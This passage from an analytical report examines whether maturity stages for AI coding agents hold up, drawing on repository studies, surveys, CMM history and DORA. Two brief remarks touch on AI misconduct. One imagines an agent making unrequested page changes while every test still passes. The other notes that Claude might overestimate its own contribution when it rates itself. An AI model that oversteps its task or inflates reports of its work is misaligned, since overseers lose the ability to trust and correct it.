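Gorman suspects that keeping a person involved is the most economical arrangement, because very good checks are expensive. But the calculation is too pessimistic about long projects, because it treats every uncaught error as permanent. Agents building Cursor's browser regularly repaired errors that others had merged, and Rašić's browser grew to 400,000 lines without becoming unmanageable.

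### What a new model does to a stage

Anderson's levels describe a repository, and much of what they describe, such as the tests, the work ledger and the record of past merges, would remain if the team switched models.

Other parts of the system are tailored to the old model. The instruction files in Anderson's repository were written in response to mistakes that particular agents kept making. Developers whose agents ignored "NEVER" rules may have strengthened the wording, which could backfire with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol that gives emphasis too much weight. The tuning file has a similar weakness, because its record of rejections shows only what the agents of early 2026 could do.

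A stage that describes only equipment can therefore apply to a repository alone, but one that also determines how much agents may do without supervision applies to the repository with a particular model and harness. The driving levels are somewhat similar, since SAE International assigns a level to the feature in use rather than to the car.

*Soei*, which grants permissions for one class of task at a time, partly allows for this, because an agent loses a permission when its results get worse. But by then some bad changes may have been merged. The shop could instead test the new model on 50 old bug reports by comparing its repairs with the ones the shop accepted, and require a person to approve every merge in the meantime.

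The comparison should cover the models' habits as well as their ability. If the new model fixes the paging bug and then rewrites the catalogue page to make two unrequested changes, every test might still pass.

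## Whether organisations climb the stages in order

Anderson's model doesn't allow organisations to skip levels and the original CMM discourages it, while Shapiro only reports a common path. A common order isn't always a necessary one. For example, most families with a dishwasher bought their fridge first, but the dishwasher would work without it.

In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Yegor Denisov-Blanch of Stanford University and colleagues studied many companies to see whether they climb the stages in order. They built the Repository AI Maturity Profile (RAMP), which assigns each repository a level based on its committed AI configuration, the files stored in the repository that tell coding agents how to work there.

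### What RAMP looks for

| Level | Name | Files that qualify a repository | What agents gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unconfigured | None | Nothing; each session starts from scratch |
| 2 | Grounded prompting | Rules, tool settings, architecture documents, coding standards | Knowledge of how the project works |
| 3 | Agent-augmented | Named agents with set roles, reusable commands, guides to particular skills | Ways to carry out repeatable tasks |
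| 4 | Orchestration | Workflows that pass work between agents, logs of agents' runs | Coordination with each other |

A repository's level is the highest level for which it has at least one file. The shop would reach Level 2 with a page of coding rules. If someone then committed a definition of a security-review agent, the shop would move to Level 3, even if nobody ever ran that agent.

The researchers developed RAMP on 441 private repositories from 27 companies that had volunteered. A program classifies each repository in three steps:

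1. It searches for files with the names and locations that 12 coding tools expect, such as CLAUDE.md, where Claude Code looks for its instructions.
2. It sorts each file into one of nine kinds, such as rules, agents or workflows. The tool's own conventions often settle the matter. Otherwise the program compares the file's location and text with a short description of each kind, and the text decides if the two point to different kinds.
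3. It gives the repository the level of its highest-ranking file.

To check the results, three people classified 195 files from 35 open-source repositories that the researchers hadn't used to develop the program. The program agreed with them on 82% of the files for which their labels gave a clear answer, and it produced the same level for 34 of the 35 repositories. The program's levels are more reliable than its file labels because a repository needs only one correctly labelled file to get the right level. The three reviewers also disagreed with each other fairly often, so some of the program's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion.

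The check is weakest at the top of the scale. The people found only three workflow files, and the program recognised none of them.

### A Guttman scale with four repositories

The researchers then used a method developed by the social scientist Louis Guttman to test whether the levels build on each other. A set of items forms a Guttman scale if everyone who has a rarer item also has all the more common ones.

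Suppose the company behind the online shop has four repositories.

| Repository | Rules (Level 2) | Named agents (Level 3) | Workflows (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mobile app | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warehouse | Yes | No | No |
| Payroll | No | No | No |

This is a perfect scale. Anyone who knows that the mobile app is at Level 3 can fill in its whole row.

Now suppose the warehouse repository has a named agent but no rules. One of the 12 answers has to change to restore the pattern, so the coefficient of reproducibility (the share of answers that fit) is 11/12, or 0.92. The usual minimum is 0.90, so a scale can pass even if one repository in four breaks the order.

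The table also has no dates, so it doesn't show whether the website's team added its rules, agents and workflows over two years or in a single afternoon.

### How well the companies' repositories fit

Of the 441 repositories, 294 were at Level 1, 109 at Level 2, 38 at Level 3 and none at Level 4. Four repositories broke the pattern because they had Level 3 files but no primary evidence of Level 2. The researchers found secondary evidence of Level 2 in all four. Each repository has three answers, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/1,323, or 0.997.

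The sample makes a high figure easy to reach. The 294 repositories at Level 1 fit the order automatically, because a repository with no AI files can't have them in the wrong combination. Every answer in the Level 4 column is "no", which adds 441 answers that can't count against the order.

The coefficient means little here because it would be high even by chance. Level 2 files appeared in 143 repositories. If teams had added Level 3 files regardless of whether they had Level 2 files, about 26 of the 38 repositories at Level 3 would have broken the pattern, but the coefficient would still have been 0.98.

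The number of exceptions is more informative than the coefficient. There were four, whereas chance would have produced 26. The researchers repeated the test on the 217 repositories with at least one AI file and got a coefficient of 0.994. Chance would have produced about 13 exceptions in this group, so the tendency is real but weaker than the coefficients suggest.

Two other measures gave mixed results. The coefficient of scalability, which allows for how common each item is, was 0.983 for all the repositories and 0.937 for the 217, well above the usual minimum of 0.60. But Loevinger's H, which compares the exceptions between pairs of items with the number expected by chance, averaged 0.299, just below the usual minimum of 0.3 for even a weak scale. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is strong overall but weak between individual pairs of items in such sparse data.

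They also acknowledge some circularity, because they defined the nine kinds of file with the levels in mind. As a check, they shuffled the kinds among the levels 10,000 times. Their arrangement fitted better than about 99% of the shuffled ones, so not just any grouping would have done as well. But rules files appear in 98% of Level 2 repositories and 84% of Level 3 repositories, which gives an arrangement with rules near the bottom a large advantage.

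### How repositories moved

To find out which files came first, the researchers studied the histories of 196 repositories that had adopted AI files, covering January 2025 to February 2026. About 96% started at Level 2, and the rest went straight to Level 3.

In 83% of the repositories, teams added files at just one level, so the evidence about order comes from only the remaining 33 or so. The paper's percentages and ratios imply that roughly 18 of these added Level 2 files first, 4 added Level 3 files first, and 11 added both on the same day.

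The history also doesn't quite match the snapshot, which has only 147 repositories above Level 1, although the history has 196 adopters and almost no abandonment. The history may include some files classed as ordinary documentation in the snapshot, so the history's percentages are best taken as approximate.

The researchers argue that the first step is the hardest, because the typical repository had been active for 633 days before its first AI file appeared. Much of that time must have passed before coding agents were practical products, so the delay is a poor measure of difficulty. The move from Level 2 to Level 3 took a median of 154 days, but that figure covers only the 18 repositories that reached Level 2 first and Level 3 at a later date.

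No repository moved down a level, but this is weak evidence that teams kept using their agents. A repository moves down only if somebody deletes files, and a team that gave up on its agents would probably leave their configuration in place.

Teams committed 73.8% of the files once and never modified them, although files added near the end of the study had little time to change. In Anderson's project, by contrast, the instructions grew as agents made new kinds of mistake. A maturity model is supposed to rank the practices that a team keeps up, and a file that nobody updates is weak evidence of such a practice.

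### Why teams might start with rules

Teams may start with rules simply because they are easier to write. A useful rules file can be a few lines long, while a named agent needs a role, a set of tools and limits on what it may do. Toolmakers also introduced rules files before most of the Level 3 formats, so early adopters had little else to commit. Either factor would produce the order in the data even if named agents worked just as well without rules.

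To show that Level 2 is necessary, researchers would have to compare teams that skipped it with similar teams that didn't. For example, they could ask a random half of a group of new adopters to start with named agents. Too few company repositories went straight to Level 3 for a useful comparison, and the paper doesn't report how well their agents worked.

The researchers also applied RAMP to 509 open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents, mainly to compare code quality at different levels. Of the 273 with AI configuration, only 11% had committed any before the month in which they began using agents. This suggests that most teams write the instructions while or after they start using agents, as Anderson did.

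### The untested step to several agents

Multi-agent orchestration is the least tested part of the scale, because no company repository reached Level 4. The researchers excluded the 10% of repositories with the most files, which on inspection were collections of templates. This was reasonable, but heavy users of agents may also have many files and so have been left out. The program also failed to recognise workflow files in the human check, which is another reason to doubt that the true number of Level 4 repositories was zero.

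The open-source sample does include Level 4 repositories, and there are more of them (40) than at Level 3 (23). This is odd if each level is supposed to be harder to reach than the one before. Perhaps some teams installed ready-made packages that contained both agents and workflows. The researchers ran the Guttman test only on the company repositories, so it isn't clear how many of the 40 also had the lower-level files.

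Individual projects have moved in both directions. Lin's browser went from one agent to thousands, while Rašić's went from many helpers back to one at a time.

### RAMP and Anderson's levels

RAMP's results can't confirm Anderson's model. RAMP and the model both have a level for written instructions, but Anderson's next level requires tests and a record of which changes people accepted, and RAMP doesn't measure either. A team with no tests could reach RAMP's Level 3 by committing a single reusable command, while a bank with excellent tests and no AI files would be at Level 1.

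RAMP also misses anything that a team doesn't commit. Nadia could run six agents at the shop every day without leaving a workflow file in the repository, and teams may keep their rules in a wiki or a review checklist. The choice of tool also affects the level. Repositories that use GitHub Copilot are concentrated at Level 1 and those that use Cursor at Levels 2 and 3, partly because some tools rely more on committed files than others.

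### What twelve companies use in production

Interviews can reveal practices that leave no files. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies. They added a Level 0 to the five-level model that Bosch and Holmström Olsson had published in 2025, before Bosch and others argued against such ladders. They assigned each company the highest level at which it used AI in an active development workflow.

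| Level | What it involves | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0, individual use | Staff use AI tools that the company hasn't provided | 0 |
| 1, AI assistants | The company provides tools for help with coding, including light use of agents | 7 |
| 2, task agents | Agents handle limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults | 4 |
| 3, collaborative AI | Agents pass subtasks to each other under human direction | 1 |
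| 4, system builders | Agents produce complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5, self-optimizing AI | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software by themselves | 0 |

The interviews didn't follow companies over time, so we can't tell from them whether companies climb the stages in order. Fewer companies are at each higher level, which fits with companies moving up in order but also with each company having started at its present level and stayed there. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, so the general level in industry may well be lower.

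The interviews are more useful for explaining what held companies back. Four of the 12 had experiments that went beyond what they used in production. One, in a safety-regulated field, had built a team of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, assessed their severity and produced a table of requirements. It couldn't deploy the system because safety work requires a tool with documented limits, and the agents' behaviour was too unpredictable for anyone to document those limits.

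A participant at a company limited to AI assistants said that judging agents against developers was "an unfair comparison" because the agents don't have all the information. The company's knowledge was scattered across many sources, and a new rules file would hardly have solved that.

The only company at Level 3 had a single cloud platform and little legacy software. These advantages probably helped it more than following any sequence of AI stages. People there still had to check whether the agents' output made sense.

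### What developers report

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes a spring pulse survey of 1,100 people, in which 59% said they used AI agents at work, up from 31% in the previous year's survey. In their current workflows, 69% reported using a single agent, 17% several specialised agents, and 16% several agents that overlapped or were coordinated. About 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves.

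Some developers therefore coordinate agents even though RAMP found no company repository at Level 4. The two results are compatible because a developer can coordinate agents without committing a workflow to the repository. Among people with overlapping or coordinated agents, 77% used agents daily, compared with 54% of those with one agent. Experience may lead people to add agents, but keen users may also be more willing to try several from the start.

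Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey had 30,903 responses. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users reported using coding agents, but only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how far people trust what AI produces. The most common answer, from 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

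These percentages may not hold for developers in general. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part in the annual survey, which Stack Overflow promotes mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The wording of the survey's main question about AI use also changed in 2026, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable.

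*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a much higher figure for unattended work, from a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said their organisation either let agents make certain changes to live systems with only automatic checks or was preparing to allow this within a year.

The question combines present practice with plans, so the share that already allowed such changes was probably lower. The July figure was 75%. Companies are unlikely to have changed their policies or plans that much in a month, and differences between the two groups of respondents probably explain part of the drop. But if part of the drop is real, some companies have become less willing to move up a stage.

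### How Anthropic measures its own work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes more detailed measures of how much AI research and development AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

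The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents for July and organised them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, created by the research group Epoch AI. "Led" appears to mean that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

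Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude did the rating, so any tendency to overestimate its own contribution would raise the 90% figure. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

The share of code that AI writes is a different measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported a much higher figure for that share in June. A programmer at the shop who traces the paging bug, decides on the repair and asks Claude to type it has led the work, even though Claude has written all the code.

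A single company-wide level would also hide the variation in the August figures. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's work, collaborated on roughly two thirds, and played a smaller part or none in the rest. Anthropic develops Claude and uses it unusually heavily, so other companies may have a different mix, but their work is unlikely to be more uniform.

### The old objection to the CMM

James Bach (1994) and Mohamed Fayad and Mauri Laitinen (1997) made a similar objection to the CMM, arguing that parts of one organisation can be at different levels. Because the CMM's levels are all-or-nothing, one weak department can hold down the rating of all the others.

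Suppose the shop's payments team plans its work carefully and measures its results, while the team that makes advertising pages improvises. The company would be at Level 1 of the CMM if both teams were assessed together. But the payments team can use its own measurements before the advertising team gets its schedules in order, so a rule against skipping levels makes little sense for the company as a whole.

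The objection is weaker within a single team. Paulk and colleagues' warning about comparing figures from projects that work differently could apply equally to two projects in the payments team. The CMM also allows some unevenness, since organisations can adopt individual practices early.

In *AI-driven Software Development*, Mandl and Mandl (2026) propose a framework with three stages (AI-assisted, AI-integrated and AI-driven development) but don't require a strict order. They expect a team to use AI code completion while trying out agents that write tests or prepare pull requests. They still attach conditions to each kind of use. AI that works with a project's own data needs automated tests and other quality checks, and agents also need narrow permissions, logs and human approval. Their case study of one medium-sized software company illustrates the framework but isn't meant to validate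 it.

Research on agents also shows differences between types of work. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a review of 92 studies, found the most mature uses in coding, testing, deployment and maintenance, where a program can check the output by running it. Work on the earlier phases of development consisted almost entirely of academic prototypes. The review concludes that checkable output is the main thing that makes adoption possible.

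Only 13 of the 92 studies took place in industry, and academics may prefer tasks with automatic checks because such tasks are easier to study. But the interviews with companies and Stack Overflow's results on trust support the same conclusion. A team could reasonably let agents repair failing tests overnight while its people still write every requirement by hand.

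## Whether higher stages bring better results

Even if companies can reach the stages in any order, they need to know whether a higher stage brings better software. If repositories with written rules for their agents have cleaner code, the agents may be following the rules, in which case any team can improve its code by adding a rules file. But careful teams may both write rules and keep their code clean, and the file would then be a sign of a careful team rather than the cause of the cleaner code.

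### A comparison with two repositories

Researchers usually can't tell real projects which tools to use, so they often rely on a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the online shop starts using a coding agent in March. By September its complexity score, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, has risen 54%, from 1,000 to 1,540. Some of that would have happened anyway, because programs tend to grow. The score of a similar bookshop that used no agent rose 10%, from 2,000 to 2,200. Dividing 1.54 by 1.10 gives 1.40, so the agent's estimated effect is a 40% increase.

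The method compares only the changes, so it doesn't matter that the bookshop's code was twice as complex from the start. Any lasting difference between the two, such as a more skilled team, also cancels out. The method fails if something else changed at the shop in the same months. If the shop had hired three programmers in March to build a new payment system, the estimate of the agent's effect would wrongly include all the complexity they added.

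The method therefore assumes that, without the agent, both repositories would have changed at the same rate. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the two changed at the same rate in the months before March.

### Cursor in 806 projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied the method to 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these to 1,380 projects that hadn't adopted it but used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity. They then used a statistical model to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, and compared the prediction with what happened.

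In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) than expected and added three to five times as many lines of code. After the second month there was no clear gain in either. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the program, rose by 30% on average, and code complexity by 42%. These increases lasted longer than the gains in output.

Much of the increase seems to have come from having more code. In a second model that accounted for each codebase's size and recent growth, Cursor had no measurable effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%.

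He and colleagues also found that complexity and warnings slow later work. But they calculate that complexity would have to triple to cancel Cursor's whole benefit, so this slowdown can't explain why the gain disappeared within two months. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. This would fit their finding that projects still produced extra code in months when somebody edited the Cursor settings. But somebody was also working on the project in those months, so some extra activity is to be expected.

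### Agents as the first AI tool or the second

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to more autonomous tools, which open whole pull requests. They counted a project as an adopter from its first agent pull request and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests. In 401 "agent-first" projects, they found no trace of an AI code editor. Another 117 projects had used one before adopting agents.

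The table sets their results beside those for Cursor. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change after adoption | Cursor (806 projects) | Agents first (401) | Agents after an AI editor (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (−6 to +12) | +36% (+23 to +51) | +3% (−14 to +23) |
| Lines added | +29% (+4 to +58) | +77% (+44 to +116) | −6% (−35 to +36) |
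| Warnings | +30% (+18 to +44) | +18% (+7 to +29) | +19% (−5 to +49) |
| Complexity | +42% (+27 to +57) | +35% (+20 to +51) | +43% (+14 to +79) |

Agarwal and colleagues summarise the drawbacks of agents as about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity. Each percentage is roughly midway between the figures for the two groups.

Of the three columns, the last comes closest to describing a team that moves up a stage, from AI in the editor to agents that work more independently. These projects had the extra complexity but sped up only briefly when they adopted agents. By the sixth month, they were making about 35% fewer commits than predicted.

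One explanation is that an AI editor had already provided most of the available gain. The projects in this group were also larger and more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) compared with 68 for the agent-first group, so their maintainers may have merged changes more carefully. The 43% is probably less reliable than the 35%, because the group is small and something was changing in these projects before the agents came: their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request.

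Commits are also a poor measure of what users receive. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents raised coding activity by 180% measured in commits, 50% at the project level and 30% in releases. If the shop's figures rose by the same percentages, 100 commits and 10 releases a year would become 280 commits and 13 releases. A staged model that relies on counts of merged changes, as Anderson's does, could easily overstate the benefit of moving to a higher stage.

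### Repositories with and without AI configuration

Neither study separates adopters by stage. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did so in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. They used RAMP, their scale of committed AI configuration, to assign levels to the projects that Agarwal and colleagues had studied, and could still trace 509 of the 518. They drew their main conclusion from the agent-first projects, because only 22 of the others had no configuration.

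| Change after adopting agents | No AI configuration (214 projects) | Some AI configuration (182 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% (+21 to +92) | +27% (+9 to +47) |
| Warnings | +24% (+7 to +44) | +14% (0 to +30) |
| Duplicated code | +15% (0 to +33) | +14% (+4 to +26) |
| Commits | +38% (+19 to +59) | +28% (+12 to +45) |
| Lines added | +48% (+2 to +115) | +69% (+30 to +119) |

Agents sped up projects both with and without configuration, but complexity rose about twice as much in those without it. The gap also widened over the six months after adoption. If a few pages of rules caused this difference, writing them would be one of the easiest improvements a software team could make.

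The difference is less certain than the averages suggest, because the ranges for complexity overlap a great deal. The researchers report that complexity rose significantly in each group, but they don't test whether the two increases differ. In a rough test that treats the two estimates as independent, a gap this large would appear about 18% of the time even if configuration made no difference. For warnings, the figure is about 40%. This test is probably a little too strict because the groups share a pool of comparison projects, but the gap in complexity is still only suggestive.

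The Cursor study gives another reason for doubt. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat its 42% rise in complexity as an average over teams with and without structured practices. But He and colleagues found their adopters by searching for committed Cursor files, so practically every project would have counted as configured on RAMP. Complexity still rose by 42%, which is between the figures for RAMP's two groups. Warnings and complexity also rose more in the months when developers were editing their Cursor files. The two studies covered different tools and periods, so this doesn't refute the later result, but it shows that a project can have a rules file and still get most of the added complexity.

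### Careful teams and better models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating" and offer several explanations for the gap. The rules may restrain the agents directly, for example by requiring them to run a style checker before they finish. They may also give a team a shared place to record what it learns about working with agents. But the files may only be a sign that a team reviews and tests its code carefully, or the configured projects may have used better models.

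The timing counts against the first explanation. The researchers assigned levels from the files present in November 2025, at the end of the study. Only 3.8% of the configured agent-first projects, or about seven, had committed a file before the month their agents arrived. In the rest, the agents arrived before the first file or in the same month. Rules added later could still have improved the code written after them. The researchers argue that some teams wrote rules because their code was getting worse, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. Teams may also have written rules once their agents were working well enough to justify the effort, which would make the benefit look too large.

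The explanation about careful teams is plausible, because agents' results depend heavily on the repository they work in. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examines how long pull requests take to be resolved. Differences between repositories account for about two fifths of the variation in resolution time for agents' pull requests. In the same set of repositories, the variation between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for humans. Resolution time doesn't measure quality, but a project's habits could well affect both.

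Results also vary substantially between agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 37,623 pull requests from agents with a group written by people. Maintainers later reverted 6.1% of those written by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those written by people and 14.5% of those written by Devin. If Codex was more common in the configured projects, those projects could look better for that reason alone. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had no data on which models the projects used, so they couldn't adjust for this.

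This kind of mix can even reverse a comparison. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests that credited a co-author with those that an agent had produced alone. For four of the five agents, maintainers merged a larger share of the collaborative pull requests. Across all five, however, they merged only 53.8% of the collaborative ones and 79.8% of the autonomous ones, because the agents had different merge rates and different shares of collaborative work. When Yu and colleagues also compared pull requests within the same repository and with a similar number of commits, no agent showed a clear difference in either direction.

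A company that simply compared merge rates at two levels of autonomy could make the same mistake. If it lets agents fix spelling errors alone and has Nadia help them with payments, the autonomous work will have a higher merge rate because the tasks are easier.

### The 40 repositories with orchestration files

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also estimated the effects at each of RAMP's four levels, the highest of which is orchestration. They used the whole sample, including projects that had used AI editors. Complexity rose by 54% at Level 1 and 40% at Level 2, with no clear rise at Levels 3 and 4. Duplicated code was the only quality measure that clearly got worse at Level 4, where it rose by 31%.

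With only 23 projects at Level 3 and 40 at Level 4, the analysis could easily have missed a real increase in complexity, so this result is weak evidence that orchestration avoids the largest drawback found at the lower levels. Only 22 of the 40 Level 4 projects were agent-first, and Level 2 made up 155 of the 182 configured projects, so the main comparison between configured and unconfigured projects mostly reflects Level 2.

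Agents that can't see each other's work could produce the rise in duplicated code, which resembles the ten versions of the same button that Cognition found. The researchers suggest instead that these projects may have used agents the most. Their data don't distinguish between the two explanations, because a workflow file doesn't show how many agents ran or whether they ran at the same time.

### The record of the Capability Maturity Model

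Companies spent years and a lot of money moving up the levels of the CMM, so there is a longer record of the results. In *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement*, Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues (1994) asked 20 early adopters for data, and 13 supplied data that was usable. The participants included Motorola, Hewlett Packard and the US Air Force.

| Result | Median | Range | Organisations |
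|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, yearly gain | 35% | 9% to 67% | 4 |
| Defects found before testing, yearly gain | 22% | 6% to 25% | 3 |
| Development time, yearly reduction | 19% | 15% to 23% | 2 |
| Defects reported after release, yearly reduction | 39% | 10% to 94% | 5 |
| Value returned per dollar spent | $5.00 | $4.00 to $8.80 | 5 |

Each of these medians comes from only two to five organisations. The highest productivity gain comes mainly from comparing two projects at one organisation. The next highest, 58% a year, falls to 28% without the code that the organisation reused from earlier work. All the participants had had good experiences with the CMM, and seven of the organisations that Herbsleb and colleagues approached dropped out, some because they couldn't release their data. The researchers acknowledged this and described the results as indicators of what was possible in a favourable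 setting.

One of their case studies also makes it less clear what produced the gains, because the site benefited from a Level 3 practice well before it had finished the work for Level 2. In April 1990 the computer company Bull's site in Phoenix began having colleagues inspect each other's designs and code, which the CMM places at Level 3. An assessment that September put the site at Level 1. Bull later estimated the savings from code inspections alone at $2.3 million, and they helped to win managers over to further improvements.

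Later studies were broader but still had the problem of selection. *After the Appraisal* (1995) reports a survey of many organisations that had gone through a CMM assessment. Respondents from higher-maturity organisations reported better products and better adherence to schedules, but they were describing their own organisations. For CMMI, the successor to the CMM, Carnegie Mellon University (2004) collected results from 23 organisations that had presented them at conferences or sent them in. Organisations that had gained nothing from the model would have had little reason to do either.

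Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, avoided some of these problems by studying 30 products from a single large IT firm. Greater maturity went with higher quality but took more effort. Having fewer faults to repair saved more effort than that, so the products took less time and work overall. Differences between companies can't explain the result, though differences between the firm's teams might. It also isn't clear how far the result applies to other firms.

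Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four organisations, all at CMM Level 5. Most of the factors that usually affect a project's effort, quality and duration had less influence in these projects than earlier research suggested. This fits the CMM's aim of making work predictable, but the study included no lower-level projects for comparison.

The CMM probably helped many of the organisations that took it seriously, since several kinds of study suggest this. That gives only limited support to today's staged models, because an organisation had to change how it planned, reviewed and measured its work to reach a higher CMM level, while a repository can reach Level 2 of RAMP with one file.

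### Capabilities instead of levels

DORA, a research programme that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018, studies what makes software teams effective. Its founders, Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reject maturity models in *DevOps Research and Assessment team dispels maturity model myths*, an excerpt from their book *Accelerate*. They object that these models lead companies to stop improving once they reach the top level, prescribe the same path for everyone, count tools instead of results, and set a fixed standard in an industry that keeps changing. They advise organisations to choose the capabilities that would help them most.

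The first objection isn't quite fair to the CMM, whose top level consists of continual improvement. The third applies well to many of the newer models, including RAMP, which is based only on files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues at least checked their levels against results, which most people who propose staged models haven't done.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA separates throughput (how quickly and how often changes reach users) from instability (how often those changes fail or need urgent repairs). In its 2024 survey, teams that used more AI did worse on both. In the 2025 survey, those that used more AI had higher throughput, but their releases were still less stable. This resembles the pattern in the open-source projects, where agents brought more code but also more complexity and warnings.

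According to DORA, AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. It lists seven capabilities that increase the benefit of AI, including a clear policy on AI, healthy data, a good internal platform and a focus on users. In a trial of generative AI at Adidas, for example, teams that could change their software independently and got fast feedback reported gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central planning system gained little or nothing.

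DORA says these practices are "proven" to amplify the benefits, which is too strong for a survey in which the same people report their AI use, practices and results at one point in time. A well-run team might score well on all three for reasons the survey doesn't measure. Still, a list of capabilities is more practical than a level because a team can work on one capability without waiting for the rest of the company to advance. A manager at Adidas, for example, could try to separate one team's software from the planning system and see whether the results improved.

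According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a May 2026 DORA report describes productivity falling for the first one to three months and then rising. The Cursor study found the opposite, an early gain that soon disappeared. The two may be measuring different things. A team can add a lot of code in its first month with a new tool but finish less work, because people are still learning to check the tool's output. A company that judged the tool after six weeks could conclude that productivity had risen or fallen, depending on whether it counted lines of code or finished work.

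### A trial that nobody seems to have run

Randomised experiments would settle many of these questions, because they would assign developers to stages by chance. The largest body of randomised evidence comes from three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks in the pooled results. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers received most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. The experiments compared developers with and without an assistant, so they don't show how much autonomy an assistant should have.

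No randomised trial from 2026 appears to compare degrees of autonomy, or one agent with several, in real teams. None seems to have introduced a higher stage to different teams at randomly chosen times either. *One Developer Is All You Need* notes that few studies examine several agents directed by one person, and it describes a single case of its own. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that set out to double its output with AI, but has no randomly chosen comparison group. The laboratory experiments on agent teams controlled the conditions, but they used set tasks and involved no developers.

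A busy project could run a useful trial with little effort. It could randomly assign each new issue either to an agent whose changes a person must approve or to one whose changes merge once the tests pass. If the true revert rates in the two groups were as far apart as the 6.1% Kraishan found for Codex and the 11.5% for people, about 430 pull requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anderson's project merged 81 pull requests a day in April, so it could collect the 860 needed in about 11 days and then wait a few weeks for the reverts.

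Complexity would be harder to study this way, because both groups of changes end up in the same codebase and affect each other. A company with many repositories could instead allow unattended merging in a few more of them each month, in random order. The repositories still waiting would serve as the comparison group, as later adopters did in the studies of Cursor and of agents. Unlike in those studies, a team's enthusiasm or discipline would not determine when it moved to the higher stage.
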